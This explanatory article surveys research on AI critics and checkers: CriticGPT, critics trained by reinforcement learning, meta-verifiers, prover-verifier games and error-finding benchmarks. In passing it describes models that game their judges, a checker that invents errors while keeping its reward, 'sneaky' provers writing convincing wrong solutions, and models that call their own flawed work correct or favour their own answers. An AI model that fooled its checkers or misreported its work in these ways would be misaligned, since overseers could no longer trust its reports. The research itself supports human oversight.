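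They then trained the model to match the experts. If an expert's rating corresponded to a 3, the training pushed the model to put most of the probability on 3, some on 2 and 4, and very little on 9. This spread reflects the experts' uncertainty. It also prevents the model from producing a middling score by putting half the probability on 0 and half on 9, which would work if only the average counted.

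The researchers repeated the experiment with five splits of the data into training and test sets. They measured how often the model ranked two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, giving more weight to mistakes where the expert saw a large difference between the critiques. The trained model did better than the original on all five test sets and closed about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8.

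Most of the improvement was on bad critiques. One test set contained 100 critiques that an expert had rated 0.1 or lower, which the researchers call "junk".

| Junk critiques | Number | Untrained model's average score | Scored 0.9 or more before training | Scored 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by people | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

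Before training, the model gave top marks to about 17 worthless critiques by models and 4 by people. It may have scored fluent, confident writing as if it were good argument. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the dataset was deliberately built to include some model-written critiques that other AI judges overrated or disagreed about, and these were more likely than usual to be overrated. After training, no worthless critiques got top marks, but any that now score 0.8 would still be badly overrated.

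The model might have learned to mark down anything that sounds like an AI. Cooper and colleagues had warned that this could work on their dataset, where model-written critiques are disproportionately weak and the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong. To test this, the researchers had the critiques reworded, and the trained model kept its advantage over the original model. This rules out simple memorisation of phrases from the training data.

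The rewriting test doesn't rule out cues that survive a change of wording, such as the kinds of point that models tend to make. The untrained model's ratings hardly changed when the wording did, so whatever led it to overrate junk was probably still there in the rewritten versions. The trained model could be relying on a different cue that also survives rewriting.

Translation into Mandarin changes the surface of a text more thoroughly, and the results were mixed. On two of the five test sets, the trained model did worse than the original. The researchers think they stopped training too early. They tried training for four times as long on only one of the five divisions of the data, but the result was encouraging. The error on Mandarin critiques fell from 0.098 before training to 0.055, almost the same as in English.

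An assistant could use such a judge to discard worthless critiques before the council sees them. But the judge produces only a number, so the council would still need a critique that explains why feeling secure is the wrong test. The researchers also hope to use similar judges to train models to write better arguments, and they expect those models to look for arguments that fool the judge.

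## How is a model trained to write useful criticism?

Any general model can try to write the critique that the council still needs, but developers train critics to write better ones. What a critic learns depends on what its training rewards. The most important outcome is whether the reader judges the answer correctly, but this is hard to reward.

### Copying human critiques

The simplest method is to have a model imitate critiques that people have written. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained a model this way to critique short summaries that answered a question about a passage. In one example, the passage was a story about "king Steve" from the video game Minecraft, but the summary set it in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game. The model also learned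 to predict whether people would find any flaw in a summary and whether they would consider a given critique helpful.

The researchers then asked people to find as many flaws as they could in summaries of passages they had not seen before. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight of the model's critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. People with this help wrote about 50% more critiques. They found something to criticize in 78% of the summaries that the model itself had written, compared with 54% for people working alone.

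To test whether people with help write more critiques only because they accept bad suggestions, the researchers had some writers put a subtle flaw into a summary and describe it. Readers working alone reported the planted flaw 27% of the time, and readers with help 45% of the time. The writers judged 71% of the critiques from readers with help to be valid, compared with 73% from readers without it. The help therefore led people to find more flaws with little or no loss of precision.

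But most of the additional flaws were minor, and the task was easy enough that people could do it in about ten minutes without help. Readers who saw critiques also rated the model's summaries lower, at an average of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6 without them. Nobody knew the correct ratings, so the experiment doesn't show whether the readers' overall judgement improved.

### Detecting a flaw without explaining it

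A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to say why. Saunders and colleagues measured this by having a model write two summaries and choosing between them in two ways. In the first, they took the summary in which the model predicted that people were less likely to find a flaw. In the second, the model criticized both summaries, a person judged how serious the criticisms were, and they took the summary with the less serious criticisms. The first method chose better summaries, which suggests that the model's predictions used information missing from its criticisms. This gap did not shrink as models got larger. It also appeared in a logic task, but it was reversed for addition problems and reading comprehension.

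The gap doesn't prove that the model had an explanation and failed to give it. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognize a writer's style and guess that this writer makes more mistakes, without having a particular flaw to report. Critics can also catch bugs that a model trained to predict them misses. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict whether someone had planted a bug in a program. Among the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

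Newer models can also get past an error without mentioning it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 into models' reasoning about grade-school problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, the DeepSeek-R1 models they tested never corrected the reasoning but still gave the right final answer. These models corrected it openly in fewer than 6% of cases, compared with 43% for Qwen3-4B. When no error was inserted, a right answer followed wrong reasoning in at most 1.9% of problems, so silent correction may be mainly a response to inserted errors. But when a model does correct an error silently, the user can't see which step was wrong.

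### How CriticGPT learned from planted bugs

In June 2024, OpenAI announced CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that critiques computer code. OpenAI intended it for the paid raters whose judgements were used to train ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), ChatGPT's mistakes were becoming subtler and harder for the raters to spot.

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT as follows:

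1. A contractor takes a program that ChatGPT wrote and adds a subtle bug.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had just found it while reviewing the code.
3. The contractor runs an existing critic on the program three times. If it catches the bug every time, the contractor tries a subtler one. (The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule.)
4. The same contractor ranks four critiques of the program, three by models and one made from their own description of the bug.
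5. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these rankings.
6. CriticGPT writes critiques, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring critiques more likely. This kind of training by trial and reward is called reinforcement learning.

For example, one program written by ChatGPT was supposed to make several separate lists. A contractor planted a bug so that it makes a single list and refers to it several times. The output looks right at first, but adding an item to one list adds it to all of them. If a critique mentions only that the function has an unhelpful name, the contractor can see at once that it missed the bug.

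Rankings are much less reliable when the code is unaltered. A contractor may be unable to tell whether an obscure complaint is correct, may not notice a bug that all the critiques missed, and may choose the critique that reads best. Many unaltered programs also contain no serious bug. Contractors agreed more often about which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a planted bug. More consistent rankings give the reward model a clearer pattern to learn. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, although the researchers measured this with an automated version of their human evaluation.

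Contractors don't plant the same mix of bugs that ChatGPT produces, and training on planted bugs taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among them.

One of CriticGPT's published critiques concerns a program that should open a file only if it is in the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's full path started with "/safedir". This check correctly accepts "/safedir/notes.txt" and rejects "/home/notes.txt", but it also accepts "/safedir2/passwords.txt", because that path starts with "/safedir" too.

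CriticGPT warned that people could get around the check with similarly named folders or with symbolic links, which are entries in one folder that lead to a file somewhere else. It suggested a function that finds the folder two paths have in common. For "/safedir" and "/safedir2/passwords.txt", that is the top-level folder "/", so the program would reject the file. But the function compares only the text of the paths, so it wouldn't stop someone from using a link. CriticGPT added that "a more robust method" would also work, but a user who copied the suggested function would fix only the problem with similarly named folders. CriticGPT also criticized the program for opening files only for reading, though the task hadn't mentioned writing to them. McAleese and colleagues say that CriticGPT overstated how serious its other objections to this program were.

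### Finding more bugs or inventing fewer

After training, CriticGPT tended to write short, cautious critiques that missed bugs. The researchers therefore added a search. A program inserts the marker that begins a quotation, which forces CriticGPT to quote a piece of the code and comment on it. CriticGPT writes four versions, the reward model picks the best two, and the program forces each to continue with another quotation. Four rounds produce 28 critiques (4 in the first round and 8 in each of the others). The program then selects the critique with the highest total:

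> total = reward score + bonus × number of highlighted problems

Suppose one critique has a reward score of 2.0 and highlights two problems, while another scores 1.4 and highlights five. With a bonus of 0.1, the totals are 2.2 and 1.9, so the short critique wins. With a bonus of 0.3, they are 2.6 and 2.9, and the long one wins. (These numbers are invented.)

Raising the bonus makes CriticGPT find more bugs but also report more trivial or imaginary ones. The standard setting produced about four highlights per critique. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for raters, because finding out would have required collecting separate training data at each setting and testing the resulting models.

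### Did CriticGPT help people judge code?

The researchers tested CriticGPT on natural errors, meaning mistakes by ChatGPT that an earlier rater had caught. Contractors preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience programming in Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. The test left out the errors that people miss, where a critic is most needed, because a person had already caught every error in it.

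Some reviewers started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments but less often added any. Their critiques were more thorough than those of people working alone. They also contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own critiques, though more than those of people working alone. Other contractors preferred the critiques written with CriticGPT's help to those written without it in 60% of comparisons. The contractors were comparing written critiques, so this result doesn't show how often either group was right about the code, although OpenAI announced it as people with CriticGPT's help outperforming those without it 60% of the time.

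A separate experiment tested whether critiques help people judge which code is correct. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a difficult programming problem, without running the code. Showing them a critique of each solution made no significant difference. The critic was an early version without the search, and it wrote only one critique per solution. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve such hard problems, and the researchers suspect that a single critique was too little effort in comparison. A critic can therefore make a review more thorough without helping the reviewer reach the right verdict.

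OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of it wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings 6% of the time.

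The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were probably worse than average, while the 6% seems to cover all answers rated flawless. The figures therefore don't show that CriticGPT made people four times as good at finding problems. If it had flagged a quarter of the answers, 24% of those would be 6% of the total. Reviewers may also have believed some invented problems, because nobody had an independent record of which answers were bad. A fairer test would give the same flagged answers to two groups, one with critiques and one without, and compare both groups' verdicts with an expert's.

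### Rewarding a critic when the answer improves

Ranking critiques takes a lot of human work. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoided the ranking by rewarding a critic model when another model used its critique to write a program that passed a set of tests.

Training began with imitation. A model wrote critiques based on test results, and the critic learned to write similar critiques without seeing those results. Reinforcement learning followed. This table shows the results on hard programming problems, as percentages of all the programs.

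| Source of the critique | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs broken | Right after one revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | – | – | 7.9% |
| Untrained model | 2.3% | 1.8% | 8.4% |
| Critic after imitation | 3.5% | 3.0% | 8.4% |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 4.7% | 0.9% | 11.8% |

When trained only by imitation, the critic did almost as much harm as good. Reinforcement learning helped mostly by teaching it to leave correct programs alone. Three rounds of criticism and revision raised the share of correct programs to 15.2%.

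The exact reward makes a large difference to how a critic behaves. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) first rewarded a critic whenever the other model's revised answer was right. The critic tended to encourage that model to keep its answer, even when it was wrong. They then tried giving 1 point for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. The critic then pushed harder for changes, which fixed more wrong answers but also put more right ones at risk. Each reward made the critic better at recognizing one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognizing the other.

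Xi and colleagues' solution was to train the critic in two stages. In the first stage, the critic earns rewards only for correctly judging whether the original answer is right. In the second, it also earns rewards for successful revisions. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, they report gains of 9.0% on the kinds of task used in training and 5.7% on others.

A correct revision doesn't prove that the critique was good, because the answering model may have fixed the answer without using the critique. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) therefore rewards a critique only if it identifies a real weakness, the answering model follows it, and that aspect of the answer improves. The critic and the answering model take turns training, so that the feedback continues to suit the answering model as it changes.

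None of these rewards depends on a human reader, so a critic could earn high rewards with terse instructions that a model can follow but a person can't evaluate. If a critic told the council's AI to "add a control group", the AI might write a better answer, but a councillor still wouldn't know why the first answer was weak.

### Checking the checker

Another option is to reward the critic for a correct verdict. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did this for mathematical proofs. Experts scored each proof 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it was sound but had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it was fatally flawed. The critic had to describe any problems and then give its own score. If its answer had the right format, its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the experts' score.

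This reward has a loophole. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because its third step is false. A checker that gives the proof 0 but invents an error in the first step still gets the full reward, although a reader who trusted its explanation would look in the wrong place.

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second checker, called a meta-verifier. Experts rated the first checker's analyses on whether the reported problems were real and justified the score, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those ratings. The researchers then multiplied the first checker's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. If the meta-verifier rates the analysis with the invented error 0, the first checker gets no reward, even though its score for the proof was right.

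With this change, the average quality of the checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and it scored proofs as accurately as before. The same meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the quality ratings, so part of the increase could come from the checker learning to write what the meta-verifier rates highly, even where the analyses are no better.

The meta-verifier also reduced the need for experts. Confirming a reported problem is easier than finding one, so the researchers had the checker analyse each new proof many times and had the meta-verifier review every problem it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed no problems, the proof got a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and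 its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in spot checks.

DeepSeek used the checker to train a model that writes proofs. When asked to write and evaluate a proof in one go, the model tended to call its work correct even when the checker easily found flaws. The researchers then rewarded it for honest self-criticism as well as good proofs. The final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition in which the best human score was 90. The checker is useful for training, but the paper doesn't test whether the checker's explanations help people judge proofs.

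Kong and colleagues trained their proof checker in a similar way, rewarding it for agreeing with the experts' analysis as well as for reaching the right verdict. It reached an F1 score of 82.1 out of 100, well above GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a more direct comparison that calculates a critique's precision and recall against critiques written by people. An invented problem lowers the score, but so does a real one that the human critics missed.

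Small models can also learn to find specific kinds of errors. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) trains a model with about 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to catch answers that misread a table. Reinforcement learning alone made its output garbled, so the model first learned to imitate a stronger one and then trained on examples with verified labels.

### Training a critic for people to use

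A critic that trains another model can afford to raise many false alarms, but a critic that people use can't. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, make this distinction in their account of the code reviewer that OpenAI's engineers use. They trained it to put precision ahead of recall, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want it to make comments for which this value is high:

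> (chance the comment is right × cost it saves) − cost of checking it − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a comment takes 5 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 10. If missing the bug would waste an hour, the comment is worth making when it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If missing it would waste only 10 minutes, the chance has to be above 75%. A reviewer should therefore report a doubtful problem if it is serious, but not if it is minor.

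Unlike CriticGPT, this reviewer can read the whole code base and run programs. In tests, GPT-5 caught more of the serious bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it had this access, and training specifically for code review improved the results further. Authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This shows that the comments are persuasive, and many are probably right, but an author might also follow a mistaken one. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

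### Training answers that people can check

Developers can train the answering model to write answers that are easier to check, instead of improving the critic. Training for correct answers alone can make answers harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model only for getting grade-school mathematics problems right. Its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable, and people with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

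The researchers instead set up a game in which a large model writes solutions and a much smaller model, the verifier, judges them. The large model earns rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions that include the latest sneaky ones. The verifier gets harder to fool, so the large model in its helpful role has to write solutions whose correctness is easy to see.

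The small verifier stands in for a person, who may also be less capable than the answering model. It worked well when its initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the answering model's. A verifier ten times smaller made the later training unstable, and one as large as the answering model didn't become harder to fool.

People judged the helpful solutions more accurately as the rounds went on, though no person had taken part in the game. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, and far more of them were correct. But the model still solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness, a gap that researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of about 60% for the model trained in the game and 80% for the one trained only for correctness.

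The sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The game therefore also produces a model good at writing subtle errors. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using this model to plant errors for training critics, which could replace some of the work CriticGPT's contractors did by hand.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by using one model to solve the problem and a second, the "translator", to rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check without changing the answer. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions 56.9%. A single model trained with a version of the original game got only 22.3%. If the solver is wrong, the translator has to keep the wrong answer, so a good translation should make the mistake easy to notice. They prove that this would hold if the game reached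 its ideal end point. But they used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to judge.

Ordinary training doesn't seem to make answers easier to check. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested seven models on mathematical and factual questions and measured how well a model's justification helps a rater tell whether its answer is right. Larger size and further training made the models much more accurate, but their justifications became no more helpful to raters and sometimes became less helpful, particularly when the answer was wrong. Most of the raters were AI models, and a small study with people supported using them in place of human raters.

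## How good are the checkers, and how is that measured?

Suppose the council receives an AI-written report on road safety that makes 1,000 claims, 50 of them false. A checking assistant flags 80% of the false claims, but also 10% of the 950 true ones. That gives 40 real errors and 95 false alarms, so the assistant's precision is 40/135, or about 30%. An assistant with the same recall that flagged only 2% of the true claims would have a precision of about 68%.

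| | Flags 10% of true claims | Flags 2% of true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors flagged | 40 | 40 |
| False alarms | 95 | 19 |
| Flags to read | 135 | 59 |
| Precision | 30% | 68% |
| Reading time at 5 minutes per flag | 11 hours 15 minutes | 4 hours 55 minutes |

A councillor who checks every flag would find the same 40 errors with either assistant, but would need more than twice as long with the worse one. Because seven in ten of its flags are false alarms, the councillor might also start dismissing flags without reading them. Both assistants miss ten false claims, so about 1% of the unflagged claims are false, compared with 5% of all claims in the report.

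Precision also depends on how common errors are. If half of the 1,000 claims were false, the assistant that flags 10% of true claims would report 400 real errors and 50 false alarms, a precision of 89%. Many tests contain about as many flawed answers as sound ones, so their precision figures are too optimistic for someone checking answers that are mostly right. Recall and the false-alarm rate are more useful to that person, who can combine them with a guess about how often the AI is wrong.

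### Where the known errors come from

To know where the errors are, testers can plant them, collect natural ones that people have caught, or ask experts to find them in answers. Each method over-represents some kinds of error.

Planting errors gives the most control. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compared how people find errors in several formats of AI reasoning. Natural errors are hard to keep constant across formats, so the researchers put exactly one error into each of 42 pieces of reasoning and checked every one by hand.

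Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems that review scientific papers. They had a model map the claims and evidence in 257 papers, then rewrite passages to contradict points at various distances from the main claims. Their best system found more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a main claim, and a smaller share of those further away. In papers withdrawn because of errors, the same system found the stated error only 26% of the time, or 16% under a stricter definition of a match.

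Differences other than planting account for some of the drop. The withdrawn papers were mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the altered ones were about AI, which the system was designed to review. For the planted errors, the researchers also gave the system credit if any one of four reviews found the contradiction. Still, awkward wording can reveal that a passage was rewritten. In a sample of 50, human raters thought 34% of the contradictions didn't flow well from the surrounding sentences, although they thought only 8% sounded obviously AI-written.

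Model-written errors can look natural without being typical of the errors people make. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), a model wrote programs that imitated students' buggy code. People mistook 84% of these programs for students' work and rated their errors as more plausible than real ones. But most of the model's programs had one clean bug, such as a wrong condition, while the students' mistakes were messier. A checker that does well on the model's programs could therefore still do badly on real homework.

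Careful design can narrow this gap. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes an error-planting program that could reproduce nearly all the mistakes the tested models made on their own. Training on the planted errors still did not teach the models to correct themselves.

Natural errors avoid the problem of artificial wording, but a collection of them includes only errors that somebody noticed. Authors or readers eventually found the errors in the withdrawn papers, so testing a checker on those papers doesn't show how it would do on errors that people miss. The test of CriticGPT on ChatGPT's natural bugs has the same limitation.

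Expert annotation can uncover unreported errors, but it is slow and experts disagree. Testers often remove the disputed cases, which makes the test less ambiguous than real life. *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of such annotations, shows how many cases this can remove.

### FindTheFlaws

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects AI answers to hard questions in medicine, law, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammatical rules. It records which answers are flawed and what is wrong with them, so researchers can score a checker separately on its verdict and on naming the flaw.

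The researchers found or created the flaws in different ways, which they explain in a longer 2025 version of *FindTheFlaws*:

- **Mathematics and related subjects:** GPT-4 put errors into expert-written solutions, and the researchers reviewed and corrected the results.
- **Graduate-level science:** GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, and experts rewrote most of them to make the errors subtler.
- **Programming:** GPT-4 planted bugs, and tests confirmed that the programs failed. The researchers deliberately chose bugs that GPT-4 then failed to notice.
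- **Medical exam questions:** these contain GPT-4's own natural errors, which clinicians explained.
- **Law, surgery and Lojban:** models argued for both the right and the wrong answer to each question, and at least two experts reviewed every sentence.

In the surgery arguments, both reviewers found a problem in 598 sentences. Only one reviewer found a problem in another 479, which the researchers left out of the scoring. They also set aside 97 of the 319 medical exam questions because neither of the two clinicians had chosen the official answer, even though the clinicians typically spent about half an hour on each question and could search the internet.

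Annotators' expectations may also affect their judgments. Partway through the study, the researchers told the clinicians that GPT-4 did badly on these questions. The clinician who reviewed every question agreed with GPT-4's answer 69% of the time before this and 58% afterwards. The other clinicians showed no clear change.

This table compares the best model on each task with human experts. The F1 scores measure how well they recognise sound answers or sentences, and the last two columns show the share of flawed ones in which they named the right flaw.

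| Material | Best model's F1 | Experts' F1 | Flaw named by best model | Flaw named by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Surgery, by sentence | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
| Law, by sentence | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban, by sentence | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments about whether code works | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments about code with the right verdict but bad reasons | – | – | 40% | 26% |

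Models did far better than the clinicians on the medical exam answers, but each clinician worked alone, and the questions came from a public collection that the models may have seen in training. In surgery, where the human score came from a majority vote of three clinicians, the clinicians and the best model scored about the same. The strongest models tested were OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, both from 2025, so newer ones may score higher.

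The bottom row shows the hardest task. The argument reaches the right verdict on whether a program works, but for a bad reason, and the judge has to find the flaw in that reason. Such arguments are common. When GPT-4 argued for the correct verdict on 648 programs, programmers found problems in 323 of its arguments. An assistant that gives the right verdict for a bad reason could teach its user something false.

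A model's verdict score also doesn't always predict its naming score. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling sound solutions from flawed ones but worse at identifying the error. If a test scored only verdicts, the two would look about equally useful to someone who wanted to fix the answer.

### Did the critique name the right error?

A program can compare two verdicts, but critiques are free text, so someone has to decide whether a critique describes the known error. With thousands of critiques to score, researchers usually have another model do this. For *FindTheFlaws*, a Claude model compared each explanation with an expert's.

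A match can be hard to define. One paper in Teo and colleagues' test was withdrawn with no explanation beyond "a flaw in Lemma 9". According to the AI review, the paper hadn't convincingly established Lemma 9, particularly its intricate algorithm. The judge didn't count this as a match under the strict rule. The looser rule credits a critique that raises a similar problem, so a vague doubt about the right lemma can score as well as a correct diagnosis.

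Recchia and colleagues tested how much this kind of ambiguity limits the scores. They showed o3 both the correct and the flawed solution to each science question and asked it to describe the first error. With this help, its description matched the official one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for the best model without help. Some of the remaining mismatches may be mistakes by o3, but others probably reflect reasonable disagreement about which step went wrong first, so a perfect score may not be possible.

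Judges also make mistakes. The judge that Teo and colleagues used for the planted contradictions almost never credited a checker with finding one in an unaltered paper, but it recognised only 87% of successful detections when tested. A judge like this would turn a true recall of 80% into a reported recall of about 69%.

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) shows that an AI judge can reliably tell whether an answer is right without reliably identifying what went wrong in the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5 examined solutions to school-level mathematics problems in eleven languages. It decided whether each answer was right, then looked for one fault: a model notices a necessary part of the problem but later drops or misuses it. Native speakers reviewed 179 of the solutions. Their agreement with Claude, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.93 on whether the answer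 was right and 0.09 on whether a wrong answer had this fault.

Beesetty tested whether the fault was too vague for anyone to identify by asking a second native speaker of each language to review the wrong answers. The two sets of reviewers agreed at 0.66, excluding cases where the second reviewer was unsure. Beesetty then gave Claude the same instructions as the people, and its agreement with the second reviewers rose from 0.15 to 0.64 on the cases it could decide, so the problem was mostly in the original prompt. That prompt defined the fault more broadly, gave no example, and asked Claude to look for evidence of several faults, which may have encouraged it to find some. Beesetty couldn't tell which of these differences mattered.

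How a test sorts faults can change its results even if the judge's observations stay the same. In Beesetty's study, half of the wrong answers showed evidence of more than one fault, and a program gave each answer a single label by checking for the faults in a fixed order. Depending on that order, the fault Beesetty was studying accounted for between 26% and 76% of the failures.

The disagreements also exposed a mistake in the test. In two problems about spotted puppies, the Bengali and Chinese translations left out that one group of puppies had spots. For one of these problems, the answer key gave 89%, but the translated text supported 11%, the models' answer. Across the two problems, Claude reported the fault in 27 of 32 solutions, while the two sets of people reported it in 4 and 8.

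Beesetty studied labels for mathematical mistakes, not critiques, and examined only one fault in detail. But a model that scores critiques must make the same sort of judgement about reasons, so testers can't assume it is reliable just because it gets the answers right. They should have at least two people score a sample, because if only one person does and disagrees with the model, testers can't tell which is wrong.

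### Should a model check its own work?

The easiest checker to use is the model that wrote the answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), by Jie Huang and colleagues, found that models became less accurate when asked to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Models have improved since then, and some now openly correct mistakes while they reason. But a model reviewing its own answer still has the training and knowledge that led to any mistake in it, and if the review takes place in the same conversation, the model also sees its earlier arguments for the answer.

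Models may also favour their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues of 20 models, which found that greater ability doesn't reduce this bias and can make it worse. If a councillor corrected an AI's answer and then asked the same AI which version was better, it might recommend the uncorrected one.

### What a second model adds

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared self-checking with review by other models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten each of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each piece, 150 in total, including false facts, contradictions and missing functions.

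Song compared ten ways of reviewing this work. In four, Claude reviewed its own work, either in the conversation where it had written it, in a second pass there, or in a new session with or without the original request. In the other six, the reviewer was GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with or without the request. Song used each method three times on every piece, for 900 sessions in total, then excluded 14 failed sessions and one set of 30 self-reviews that might not have been genuine model output.

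| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, with the request | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| Claude, new session, without the request | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude, same conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the request | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the request | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude, second pass in the same conversation | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

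Only the second pass differed reliably from Claude's review in a new session. Asking a model to look again may therefore be worse than starting a new conversation. But in the second pass, Claude had instructions to concentrate on parts it hadn't mentioned before, so it may have left out errors it had already reported.

The two models did better on different kinds of work, which the averages don't show. Claude scored higher on code in a new session (an F1 of 40.7%, against 37.2% for GPT-5.4), but GPT-5.4 scored higher on tutorials (42.1% against 24.5%). GPT-5.4 was also better at finding false facts (58% against 48%) and contradictions (53% against 37%). Neither found many missing functions (21% and 19%), which fits the earlier evidence that omissions are hard to notice.

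The main result is that replacing one of two Claude reviews with a GPT-5.4 review raised the share of planted errors matched by 14 percentage points. Two reviews by Claude, each in a new session and without the request, together matched 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%). One such review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, also without the request, matched 85 (56.7%). This pair still missed 65 errors, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only to 58.0%.

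Even 56.7% is a favourable figure, because it is the highest from any combination of runs. Other pairings of one Claude review with one GPT-5.4 review matched as few as 44.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews matched between 30.0% and 42.7%.

It is also unclear whether the gain came from using a different model or a better reviewer. On the pieces where this comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 matched 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair matched 82, a difference that could be due to chance. When Song repeated the comparison on published results from another test, which used older models, the mixed pair had no detectable advantage.

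The scoring adds more doubt. Song used a program that gave each finding points for citing the right line, sharing keywords with the description of the planted error, and naming the right type of error. Citing the exact line was enough for a match, so if a reviewer complained about a variable's name on a line with a planted bug, the program could record the bug as found. If a reviewer reported a real error that Claude had made by accident, the program would count it as a false alarm, because it checked findings only against the planted errors.

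The program may also have missed some of Claude's correct findings, because its keywords were in Korean. In the run behind the main result, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, while the other reviewers mostly wrote in Korean. Any missed findings would exaggerate the benefit of adding GPT-5.4. Song didn't check the matches by hand.

A user would also have to deal with false alarms caused by gaps in the second model's knowledge. These seemed to make up about 9% of the other models' false alarms, and most often the model had flagged a real feature or tool as nonexistent. The reviewers' severity ratings did little to separate false alarms from real errors, since they rated 55% of the false alarms as major or critical, compared with 70% of the matched errors.

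In a smaller test on 12 news articles, GPT-5.4 found 76.7% of the errors that professional fact-checkers had identified, combining the results of three attempts. Precision was between 12.7% and 15.5% for every reviewer, so a user would have to read six to eight flags for each listed error found. As with the planted errors, some of the other flags may have been real errors that weren't on the list.

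### Checkers that fail together

A second checker helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses. If each checker misses 20% of the errors, 4% will get past both when their misses are unrelated, and 20% will get past both when they miss the same errors.

Song's main result falls between these extremes. Claude matched 56 errors and GPT-5.4 matched 64. If their successes had been unrelated, they would have had about 24 errors in common and matched about 96 different errors in total. They actually had 35 in common and matched 85 in total. Some extra overlap is to be expected, because obvious errors are easier than subtle ones for every checker.

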